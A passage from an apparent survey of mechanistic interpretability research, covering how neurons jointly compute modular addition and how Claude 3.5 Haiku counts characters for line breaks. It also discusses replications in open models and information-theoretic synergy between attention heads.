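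To evaluate the integral, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ. The curve becomes

ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)).

The second cosine expands into cos 2θ · cos(k(a + b − c)) plus a similar product of sines. The sine part cancels because its values at θ and −θ are opposite. The ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, which leaves

cos(k(a + b − c)) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

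with θ running from −π/2 to π/2. This is the score that the network needs. The angle doubles in the sum, although no neuron doubles it. If the common factor is negative, the neurons with opposite phases become active instead, and the integral has the same value.

### The sum with four, eight and sixteen neurons

Suppose the neurons have equal weights and evenly spaced phases, starting at 0 degrees, and k(a + b) is 90 degrees. The correct scores are then (2/3) cos(90° − kc), which equals 0.667 sin(kc). With eight neurons, only three are active.

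| Phase | Activity | Pattern added to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | cos(kc) |
| 270° | 0.71 | −cos(kc) |
| 315° | 1 | sin(kc) |

Two of the three neurons give their highest scores to answers that are 90 degrees off in opposite directions, so their contributions cancel. The remaining pattern, multiplied by the spacing of 2π/8, is 0.785 sin(kc), which has the right shape but is 18% too large. With four neurons, only those at 0 and 270 degrees are active. They cancel exactly, so every answer scores zero and the scores don't identify the correct one.

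The next table compares the sums by their largest error over all combinations of a + b and c, relative to the integral's peak of 2/3.

| Evenly spaced neurons | Scores when k(a + b) = 90° | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 136% |
| 8 | 0.785 sin(kc) | 18% |
| 16 | 0.693 sin(kc) | 4% |
| Integral | 0.667 sin(kc) | 0% |

Four neurons fail because they leave an unwanted term in the output. When a neuron's activity multiplies its output pattern, the result contains the wanted term, cos(k(a + b − c)), and an equally large unwanted one, cos(k(a + b + c) + 4φ), where φ is the neuron's phase. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both terms for neurons that square their input. If the phases are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, 4φ is always a whole number of turns, so the unwanted terms add up just as the wanted ones do. With eight evenly spaced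 phases, 4φ alternates between whole turns and half turns, so the unwanted terms cancel.

The output patterns lead to the same conclusion. Doubling the four phases gives only 0 and 180 degrees, modulo 360. The four neurons can therefore produce only multiples of cos(kc), which give c and −c the same score.

The error can also be reduced without adding neurons. Five evenly spaced phases would have a maximum error of 11%, which is lower than with eight phases. Neurons that square their input would need only three phases to compute the sum exactly, so modular addition does not in itself require a large population. ReLU neurons need more because their response has a sharp corner, which introduces further unwanted terms.

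### What a single neuron does and does not explain

A neuron's input can also be written as the average of cos(ka + φ) and cos(kb + φ). An accurate label for the neuron would be "responds when a and b are both near a certain angle on the circle for frequency 12". Someone who knew only this label would have little idea how the network adds.

The label "detects sums near a certain angle" is closer to the algorithm but does not fit the neuron's behaviour well. A neuron with phase 0 favours sums at 0 degrees. It is active if a is at 20 degrees and b is at −20, but silent if a is at 160 and b is at −160, even though the sum is the same. In the second case, the neuron with the opposite phase responds instead, and its output favours the same answer.

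Removing a neuron also reveals little. In the trained network, the phases in the group for frequency 12 were 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. Removing one neuron takes away a rectangle of that width and a height of at most 1, so it could change the group's score by at most 0.054, or 8% of its peak. Three other groups also contribute to the total.

The four groups are easier to defend as parts than single neurons are. One group alone would barely separate the right answer from the nearest wrong one on its circle, which would score 0.994 if the right answer scored 1. But a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. If the four frequencies count equally, and the effect of a − b is ignored, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong one scores 1.89. Each group therefore has a definable job, which its neurons share. Claim 3, that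 no small set of parts carries the computation, describes the neurons within a group better than it describes the whole network.

### How closely trained networks follow the integral

When Yip and colleagues calculated the sum for all inputs, it differed from the integral by 3–5% of the integral's average size. This is surprisingly accurate given how unevenly the phases were spaced. The gaps between neighbouring phases had a standard deviation of 0.049 radians, nearly as large as their mean. Random phases would be about as unevenly spaced, but 116 of them with equal weights would typically give an error of around 40%. So training must have balanced the phases and weights better than the gaps suggest. Yip and colleagues think crowded stretches of the circle partly compensate for sparse ones, but they do not know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

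They also trained networks from 150 other random starting points. Of the 151 networks in total, 100 had no mismatched neurons, meaning that each neuron's main frequency was the same at its input and output, ignoring neurons whose largest term was constant. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Of the 100, 78 showed the doubled phase clearly (an R² above 0.9) at every frequency, and 54 met a fairly lenient test for evenly spread phases. Even so, the sum was within 10% of the integral for 295 of the 358 frequency groups in these 100 networks. The integral therefore describes most of the networks well, but not every network that learns the task.

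The account also needed a correction. The pizza formula, including its factor for a − b, explained 86% of the variance in the original network's scores, while the clock formula explained 98%. This is odd for a network that averages its inputs. The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

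which helps most when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, exactly where the pizza algorithm has almost no signal. For most neurons, everything outside the main frequency made up less than 4% of the input's variance, yet it changed which formula fitted the scores best.

### How the neurons come to cooperate

He et al. showed mathematically that spreading an integral over many neurons requires little coordination between them during training, at least for squaring neurons early in training from small random weights. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its output phase closest to twice its input phase, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. The same process moves the output phase toward twice the input phase. Because the neurons start with random phases, their final phases are spread around the circle.

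Their experiments on ReLU networks with 512 neurons and p = 23 produced the same pattern. When the researchers replaced the ReLU with the absolute value or the square after training, the network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level expected from guessing. Only the part of the response that is the same for positive and negative inputs matters, because neurons with opposite phases cancel the rest. In the context-dependent networks described earlier, by contrast, the mechanism depended on the exact shape of each neuron's response.

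*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random phases and matching output phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This resembles the rank-one network, in which new random weights from the same distribution preserved the computation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in a generalised version of modular addition, each neuron also settles on a single frequency, with matching phases.

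Training does not guarantee this outcome for every neuron. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs a network with one ReLU neuron that becomes permanently inactive during training, with its weights spread equally across all frequencies.

### Measuring whether an explanation is compact

A one-line formula should count as a compact explanation of a network only if it also predicts what the network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this by using an explanation to prove a guarantee about the network's performance, then measuring how strong the guarantee is and how much computation it takes to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these as tests of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee but saves no computation,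 so it demonstrates no understanding. The 2024 paper tried the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found preliminary evidence that better explanations lead to shorter proofs.

In Yip and colleagues' network, each of the 512 neurons reads from and writes to a residual stream with 128 dimensions. Checking the MLP on all 3,481 input pairs takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, or 228 million. Reading each weight and each pair once would take about 69,000. Yip and colleagues aimed for a method like the latter, in which the number of operations grows only in proportion to the size of the network plus the number of inputs.

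The integral makes this possible for the main part of the computation. The slope of the curve is never steeper than 2, so at any point the height of a rectangle differs from the curve by at most twice that point's distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these possible errors takes one pass over the neurons, and the total does not depend on a, b or c. Yip and colleagues also allowed for output phases that were not exactly doubled, and their bounds on the error were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size.

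An error bound below 100% shows that the explanation has some content, because predicting zero for everything would give an error of 100%. But the bound is far above the actual error of 3–5% and too loose to guarantee correct answers. It also leaves out some smaller contributions, including those from the secondary frequencies. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* had identified a similar obstacle, in which small errors with no known pattern accumulate when a proof has to assume the worst case. So the description is short and accurate in practice, but researchers using little computation can prove only a much weaker version of it.

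### Features and computational primitives

Lawrence Chan, who worked on both Nanda and colleagues' analysis and this one, argues more generally that two common meanings of "feature" can refer to different things. People often define features as the basic operations, or computational primitives, of the algorithm that a network implements. In practice they usually mean properties of the input that a network represents and that researchers can manipulate to change its behaviour sensibly.

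Researchers knew the relevant features of the modular addition networks for more than a year before they understood the MLP. Nanda and colleagues had identified the sines and cosines that enter and leave the MLP, and reported that it multiplied them together. Chan later guessed that the neurons did this by approximating two squares with straight segments and subtracting one from the other, since (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy. The integral turned out to be a better account. The features were real, but they were compatible with several mechanisms.

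Chan proposes a spectrum of features. At one end, a feature stands for a single memorised input. In the middle, features divide the inputs into classes that the network treats alike. At the other end, features are the primitives themselves, which Chan thinks researchers have identified with confidence only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. Features of the middle kind can still be useful, because if a network behaves the same way throughout a class, a researcher can test a few members instead of all of them, as programmers do when testing software.

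The 512 neurons and their weights are a circuit, as a defender of components could point out, since circuits were always supposed to include the weights between features. But this circuit is the MLP itself. It becomes an explanation only when somebody notices that the neurons' terms add up to an integral, which can't be seen by looking at any one neuron.

### One account of the clock and the pizza

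Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference between the two algorithms of 2023 was mostly in how researchers had described the networks. The algorithms had seemed to refute the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task learn the same circuits. If tiny transformers could add in unrelated ways, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all these networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a group of neurons with one frequency can still narrow the answer down to numbers that are close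 together on its circle. Combining several frequencies then singles out one answer.

The number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with p. For p = 59, their theorem implies that with five random frequencies, the right answer has at least a 90% chance of beating every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. The theorem assumes ideal clock scores. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks used between three and five frequencies.

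*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) studies the shape of the activity within each frequency group. In the paper's model, a first-layer neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b, each with its own phase. If each neuron's two phases are equal, the inputs to the group depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the summed points, and fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers and form a torus.

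The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In the designs associated with the clock and the pizza, the neurons' two phases were usually nearly equal. They also found that two directions captured more than 99% of the variance in a frequency group from one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks, and that the points formed the same disc as in a pizza network. Only the design that kept a and b separate at the input produced a torus. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that both kinds of transformer contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like combinations in later layers and in the scores.

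Calling the clock and pizza designs "the same algorithm" may be slightly too strong. Their phase distributions were very similar but differed by more than chance, and one of the measures from 2023 still separated most networks of the two designs. Some neurons in the clock design also used attention as a weak form of multiplication. It seems fair to call the designs variants of one method that differ in how much attention contributes.

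The unifying account is compatible with the integral explanation. It describes the disc that a group of neurons represents before the ReLU, while the integral explains how the group's output turns that disc into scores. But the account does weaken the case against recurring circuits, because networks that looked different neuron by neuron had the same geometry when whole frequency groups were compared.

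McCracken and colleagues could not determine how many neurons each frequency needs. The worked sum suggests that sixteen would be plenty if their phases were evenly spaced, but the trained network used about 116 for one frequency, and nobody has explained what the rest are for.

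## How a language model counts characters with several heads

The networks that learned modular addition were tiny and did nothing else. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that several attention heads share a computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They studied how the model breaks lines in text with a maximum line width, such as old emails and court rulings.

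One of their prompts wraps at 50 characters, and its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. If the prompt gives atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

A person can see at a glance whether the next word will fit on the line, but the model receives only tokens, which carry no explicit record of their length, and the prompt doesn't state the line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet written. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line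 breaks with high probability by the third line.

### A count that lies on a curve

A dictionary of ten million learned features contains ten whose activity tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Their ranges overlap, so most counts activate two of them. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

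The researchers also averaged an early layer's activity over all tokens with the same count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of the variance among them. Although the curve bends through six dimensions, it is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number gives the position on it.

When the researchers removed the main directions of this subspace, Haiku's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activity for the true count with the average for other counts. Doing this in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

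A linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a straight line might seem sufficient. But if each count were a distance along a line, the activity for 150 would have to be far larger than the activity for 1, and a transformer rescales its activity before each step, which removes most differences in size. On a circle, every count has the same size, but neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart. Adding circles that turn faster helps. Suppose 150 counts cover one full turn, so that count i has the angle θ = 2.4i degrees, and let

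v(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√3.

The dot product of two counts then depends only on the angle Δ between them:

(cos Δ + cos 2Δ + cos 3Δ)/3.

| Characters apart | Similarity on one circle | Similarity on three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 53 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

Three circles make it much easier to distinguish counts that are ten characters apart, but similarity then falls, rises and falls again with distance instead of falling steadily. Gurnee and colleagues found such ripples in Haiku and showed that they arise when many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to share a few dimensions. In Haiku's curve, unlike the three circles, higher counts are less sharply separated, but sines and cosines still explained at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible directions.

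### Sliding one curve along another

At each line break, the model also stores the length of the finished line on a second curve. An attention head then compares the two curves. It multiplies the activity at the current position by one matrix and the activity at each earlier position by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier position gets.

If counts were distances along a line, this dot product would be proportional to the count times the width. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would score 2,100, while a count of 60 and a width of 100 would score 6,000, although only the first line is nearly full. With the three circles, a matrix can turn the first circle by some angle, the second by twice that angle and the third by three times. This rotation slides every count forward by the same number of characters, ε. The dot product with the width then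 peaks when

width − count = ε,

whatever the width is.

Gurnee and colleagues call this operation twisting, and the heads that do it boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues report that a boundary head's matrices align each count with a slightly larger width, bringing the similarity close to 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

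### Three heads for one distance

One boundary head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. Suppose it divides its attention between the last line break, with weight w, and one other position. If the two positions contribute the vectors p and q, the head's output is

wp + (1 − w)q,

which always lies on the straight line between p and q. The weight w also rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches, so two different distances can produce the same output. One of Haiku's heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

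A second head with a different peak can separate counts at which the first head has the same weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first head's weights are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 when 5, 11 and 17 characters remain, and the second head's weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. If the two heads write in perpendicular directions, their joint outputs are (0.4, 0.1), (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), which are all different.

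Haiku uses three heads in one layer, and each is most sensitive over a different range.

| Boundary head | Remaining characters over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, and only their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. Similar groups of about three heads occur in other layers. After the researchers found the first boundary head, they predicted that there were others, because one head could not produce the curvature, and then found them. Removing the two-dimensional subspace again mainly harmed line-break prediction, and changing its representation of the space left on the line changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

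Later in the network, the remaining space i and the length j of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The word fits if i − j ≥ 0, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activity in three dimensions and tested it on real text. It would rank a place with a line break above one without 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku sometimes predicts the wrong word. The researchers also think that words made of several tokens require more than this boundary.

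### How early heads share the counting

The count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis because attention affected the count four times as much.

An idealised head could count characters alone by giving each token since the last line break a fixed share α of its attention and the rest to the line break. Each token contributes a vector whose length is proportional to its number of characters, and the line break contributes nothing. With α = 0.05 and tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters, the output has length 0.05 × 13 = 0.65. At this α, 20 tokens use up all of the head's attention, and its output can only move along a straight line.

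The real heads are cruder and cover different parts of the line. One head in the first layer attends only to the line break for about four tokens, shifting the model's estimate toward 5–20 characters and away from 30–80, since four tokens rarely make 30 characters. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the line break, and its default estimate is 40 characters, at roughly five per token. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are shorter than average and raises it if they are longer. Between about four and eight tokens, it blends the two estimates.

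Other heads make the same switch at other points in the line of text. Each first-layer head's output follows a nearly straight line, but the heads move along their lines at different points in the text, so the sum of their outputs curves. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Second-layer heads use this estimate as well as the token lengths, and eleven heads across both layers reach an R² of 0.97.

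The researchers used this account to construct what they call a visual illusion. In listings of changes to code, the characters "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@". In the original aluminum prompt, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted a line break.

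They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that disrupted it strongly were mostly symbols from code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This fits the account, although code symbols might also make the model less certain that it is reading wrapped prose.

### Features and curves as two descriptions

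The ten features and the curve describe the same activity. In terms of features, the count is a list of ten strengths, and a boundary head is a table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. In terms of the curve, the count is a position on it, and the head slides one curve along another.

The descriptions make slightly different predictions about the activity. Two neighbouring features can produce only nearly straight segments between their directions, so a reconstruction from ten features should have kinks. It has mild ones, but it still reproduces the 150 averages well. The curve shows why a head works at every width and why one head is not enough.

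The larger difference between the feature and curve descriptions is their length. If there are about ten features for count and ten for width, describing one boundary head takes a table of 100 interactions, and describing three takes 300. With the curve, describing each head takes little more than one number, its offset. Specifying the curve itself takes another 900 numbers as a list of 150 points in six dimensions, but far fewer if a few sines and cosines are accurate enough. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a complexity tax.

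The researchers began with probes and patching but made little progress, because they did not know which quantities to look for or that the model stored the width only at line breaks. The features then led them to the right variables, although dozens of features looked vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text with controlled widths. Finding the curve also required knowing that the variable was a count, and most concepts are harder to list in order than counts are.

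The interventions do not favour either description, because they change a whole subspace that contains both the features and the curve. Strengthening a single feature would be more informative. If later layers use the curve, strengthening one feature should push the activity off the curve and produce odd behaviour, whereas moving the activity along the curve should change the model's count smoothly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that steering a model with one feature often fails because it pushes activity off such curves. When they moved activity in the open model Llama-3.1-8B between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

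Haiku may be an unusually tidy case. Dictionaries of different sizes divided its character count into similar ranges, though some features split further by line width. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line gives the count features a natural anchor, which many other concepts would lack. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders spread a manifold over many partly redundant features, far more than the dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

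A partial remedy is to group features by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues used this method to recover known manifolds for temperature and colour, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method unreliable, though, because many features respond to several things.

### Looking for the same structure in open models

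Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so they have to run replications on other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) compares several families on text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | R² of the best linear probe for the count | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
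| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |

The stronger models had a curve ordered by count, and Llama and Gemma had features that peaked at different positions along the line of text. The largest GPT-2 did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone did not explain which models could do the task. A readable count did not guarantee good line breaks either. The two Pythia models had almost the same probe score, but the larger predicted nearly twice as many line breaks as the smaller, which may lack a good way to use its count.

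The results differed from Haiku's in two ways. The count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and in all the models except GPT-2, three directions captured at least 94% of the variance among the averages, whereas Haiku's curve needed six. The difference in dimensions may come from the test, which wrapped every line at 150 characters. The remaining space was therefore roughly 150 minus the count, so probing cannot show which of the two a model tracks. T-Tech also did not look for boundary heads or change the models' activity, so its replication supports the curve but does not test the algorithm.

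Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in four other tasks, using two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. The results varied with the task:

| Quantity | Directions needed for 90% of the variance among averages |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column of a table | 1 |
| Row of a table | 1–4, depending on the model |
| Indentation of code | 2–3 |
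| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 4–5, with no clear order |

They regard the first two as replications of the curve in Haiku. But a curve that bends through six dimensions should need more than one direction. For brackets in one of the Gemma models, the directions for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 differed, so the single direction may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them.

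Their evidence about heads is also hard to compare with the evidence from Haiku. They measured twisting by how much a head changed the distances between values. A head that slides a curve along itself preserves those distances, so it would score close to zero. The high scores they found for indentation in Qwen therefore indicate that the heads changed the curve in some other way, although they kept the values in order.

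To test the subspaces, Bassi and Tomar swapped a token's activity along three directions with that of a token that had a different value. In the smaller Gemma model, this reduced a probe's accuracy on indentation from 93% to 43%, while swapping along random directions had no effect. But this only measures what the probe can decode, and they did not test whether the model's own predictions changed.

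### Addition on several circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reports a different joint computation in Llama-3.1-8B. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents months on a circle, where it could find the answer by moving half a turn.

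They learned which subspaces held the month, the offset and the answer, then swapped their contents between prompts. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the month or the offset separately with over 95% success. After that MLP they could not do so cleanly, which suggests it had combined the two. Moving the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Moving the result of a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. The model often had the correct sum even when it had named the wrong month.

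The model represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of them has a period of 12, the number of months in a year.

| Period of the circle | Remainder of 14 | Angle for 14 | Angle between 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 4 | 288° | 72° |
| 10 | 4 | 144° | 36° |
| 20 | 14 | 252° | 18° |
| 50 | 14 | 100.8° | 7.2° |
| 100 | 14 | 50.4° | 3.6° |

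The large circles distinguish sums that are far apart, and the small ones distinguish neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that write to the period-2 circle, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The smaller drop came mostly from errors on large numbers, so the search probably missed some neurons for the larger circles.

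Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activity. In questions about time, for example, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore responds to 15:00 plus six hours. It then adds an arrow in the plane of the circle with period 5. Other neurons add arrows in the same plane, and the sum of all the arrows points to the answer's angle. The neurons in the modular addition networks also combine their outputs this way, but a single frequency there had about 116 neurons, compared with an average of fewer than five per circle here.

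To check that the model uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues set them to the angles for a different sum, and the answers changed accordingly. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The researchers also studied only one model and did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

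The circle of months remains readable at the word "August" throughout, but the model does not compute the sum by moving around it. As with the circles in the motor cortex, the mechanism cannot be inferred from the shape alone.

### Joint results from separately identified parts

Both cases support claim 2, that parts appear after a change of coordinates. In Haiku, six directions represent the count and two represent the remaining space, and removing either subspace mainly harms line breaks. Llama's circles are also subspaces that don't align with the residual stream's coordinates. The cases give little support to claim 1, that no single neuron has a single job, because each of the 28 neurons in Llama works mainly with one circle and behaves similarly across tasks. These neurons may still do other things in text unrelated to sums.

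Claim 3 requires a computation that has a short description but is not carried out by a small set of parts. The boundary heads meet the first condition, because "three heads compare the same curves at different offsets" describes most of what they do. They fail the second, because there are only three of them and a researcher can name the range of each. The early counting heads and the neurons in Llama are also few enough to list. These computations are joint in a weaker sense, in that a few parts each supply a piece of the result and only their sum is precise enough.

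Gurnee and colleagues could therefore identify the heads one at a time, from their weights and attention patterns, although no head produces the result alone. They could not learn why the model needs a given head by studying that head alone, because the answer depends on which distances the other heads fail to separate. If this account is right, removing one boundary head should reduce the model's ability to separate some distances much more than others. The ablations in Haiku removed subspaces instead of individual heads, so they do not test this.

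## Whether the work divides among attention heads in one way

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could describe each boundary head by itself, although it took three of them together to measure the remaining space precisely. Treating heads as parts would be harder to justify if some information existed only in groups of heads, because descriptions of single heads would leave it out. It would also be harder to justify if a model could do the same job using several different sets of heads, because no single list of heads would be correct.

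### Information that only a group carries

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how many bits someone learns about Y from seeing X. A source that reveals the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit about it. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four amounts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is available from only one of them. Synergistic information (S) is available from the two together but from neither alone. The amounts satisfy

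I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁,

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the decomposition needs one more rule. A common choice is to set R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). If Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin tosses, neither toss alone gives any information about Y, but together they give 1 bit, so all of the information is synergy.

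Let a signal s be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let n be a whole number from 0 to 99, all equally likely. One head carries X₁ = s + n and another carries X₂ = n. If X₁ is 37, then either s = 0 and n = 37, or s = 1 and n = 36, and these are equally likely. X₁ alone determines s only when it is 0 or 100, which happens 1% of the time, but X₁ − X₂ always equals s.

| Parts | Bits about s from the first part | From the second part | From both | Synergy |
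|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| X₁ − X₂ and X₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows describe the same system in different coordinates. The choice of redundancy rule makes no difference here, because a part that carries no information about s has none to share. This change of coordinates removes even the synergy in exclusive-or, since a − b is zero exactly when a and b are equal. Synergy therefore depends on how the system is divided into parts, and a high value for two heads may only mean that heads are the wrong parts to use.

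This is a practical concern in a transformer because the residual stream sums the heads' outputs. If one head writes s + n along some direction and another writes −n along the same direction, the stream contains s, which a later layer can read without combining two separate signals.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they measured it between experts (blocks of neurons) instead.

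Each model wrote 100-token answers to prompts in six categories, such as correcting grammar and basic arithmetic. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much information the two lengths at one token provide about the two lengths at the next, then separated out the part that was synergistic at both tokens and the part that was redundant at both. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

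The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late layers. Untrained networks lacked this pattern, and in Pythia-1B it emerged gradually during training. The researchers compare this to the human brain, where earlier work found redundancy mostly in sensory and motor areas and synergy in areas linked to complex thought.

Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered them least.

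The researchers also fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half gave better MATH scores than updating a random half or the redundant half, by about 1.4 and 5.0 standard deviations respectively over five runs of each kind. These gaps can still be small in percentage points if scores vary little between runs. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. They attribute this contrast to reinforcement learning encouraging generalisation and supervised training encouraging memorisation.

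These experiments are good evidence that the heads with high synergy matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of their synergy. Those heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the randomly chosen heads come from every layer, so depth alone might explain the differences. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would be more convincing.

The measure also uses only the length of a head's output, so it misses the difference between (3, 4) for one meaning and (−3, −4) for another, which both have length 5. It looks only at pairs, so it misses anything that requires three heads at once. For example, knowing the states of any two of three independent on-off units doesn't tell you whether an odd number of the three are on. And because the target was each pair's own later activity, the synergy was not necessarily about the text or the correct answer.

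### Synergy as a test of emergence

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose using synergy to decide when an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. They argue that researchers call abilities emergent without a shared criterion, so nobody can properly dispute the claims. Under their proposal, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. A claim of emergence could then be shown false in a given case, and it would not depend on how a benchmark scores performance.

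One practical version takes a quantity V that describes the whole system, and compares how well V predicts its own later value with how well the separate parts predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later).

If Ψ is positive, V predicts more than the sum of the parts' separate contributions. Riedl and Rosas warn that redundancy can make Ψ negative even when there is synergy, because the sum then counts the same information many times.

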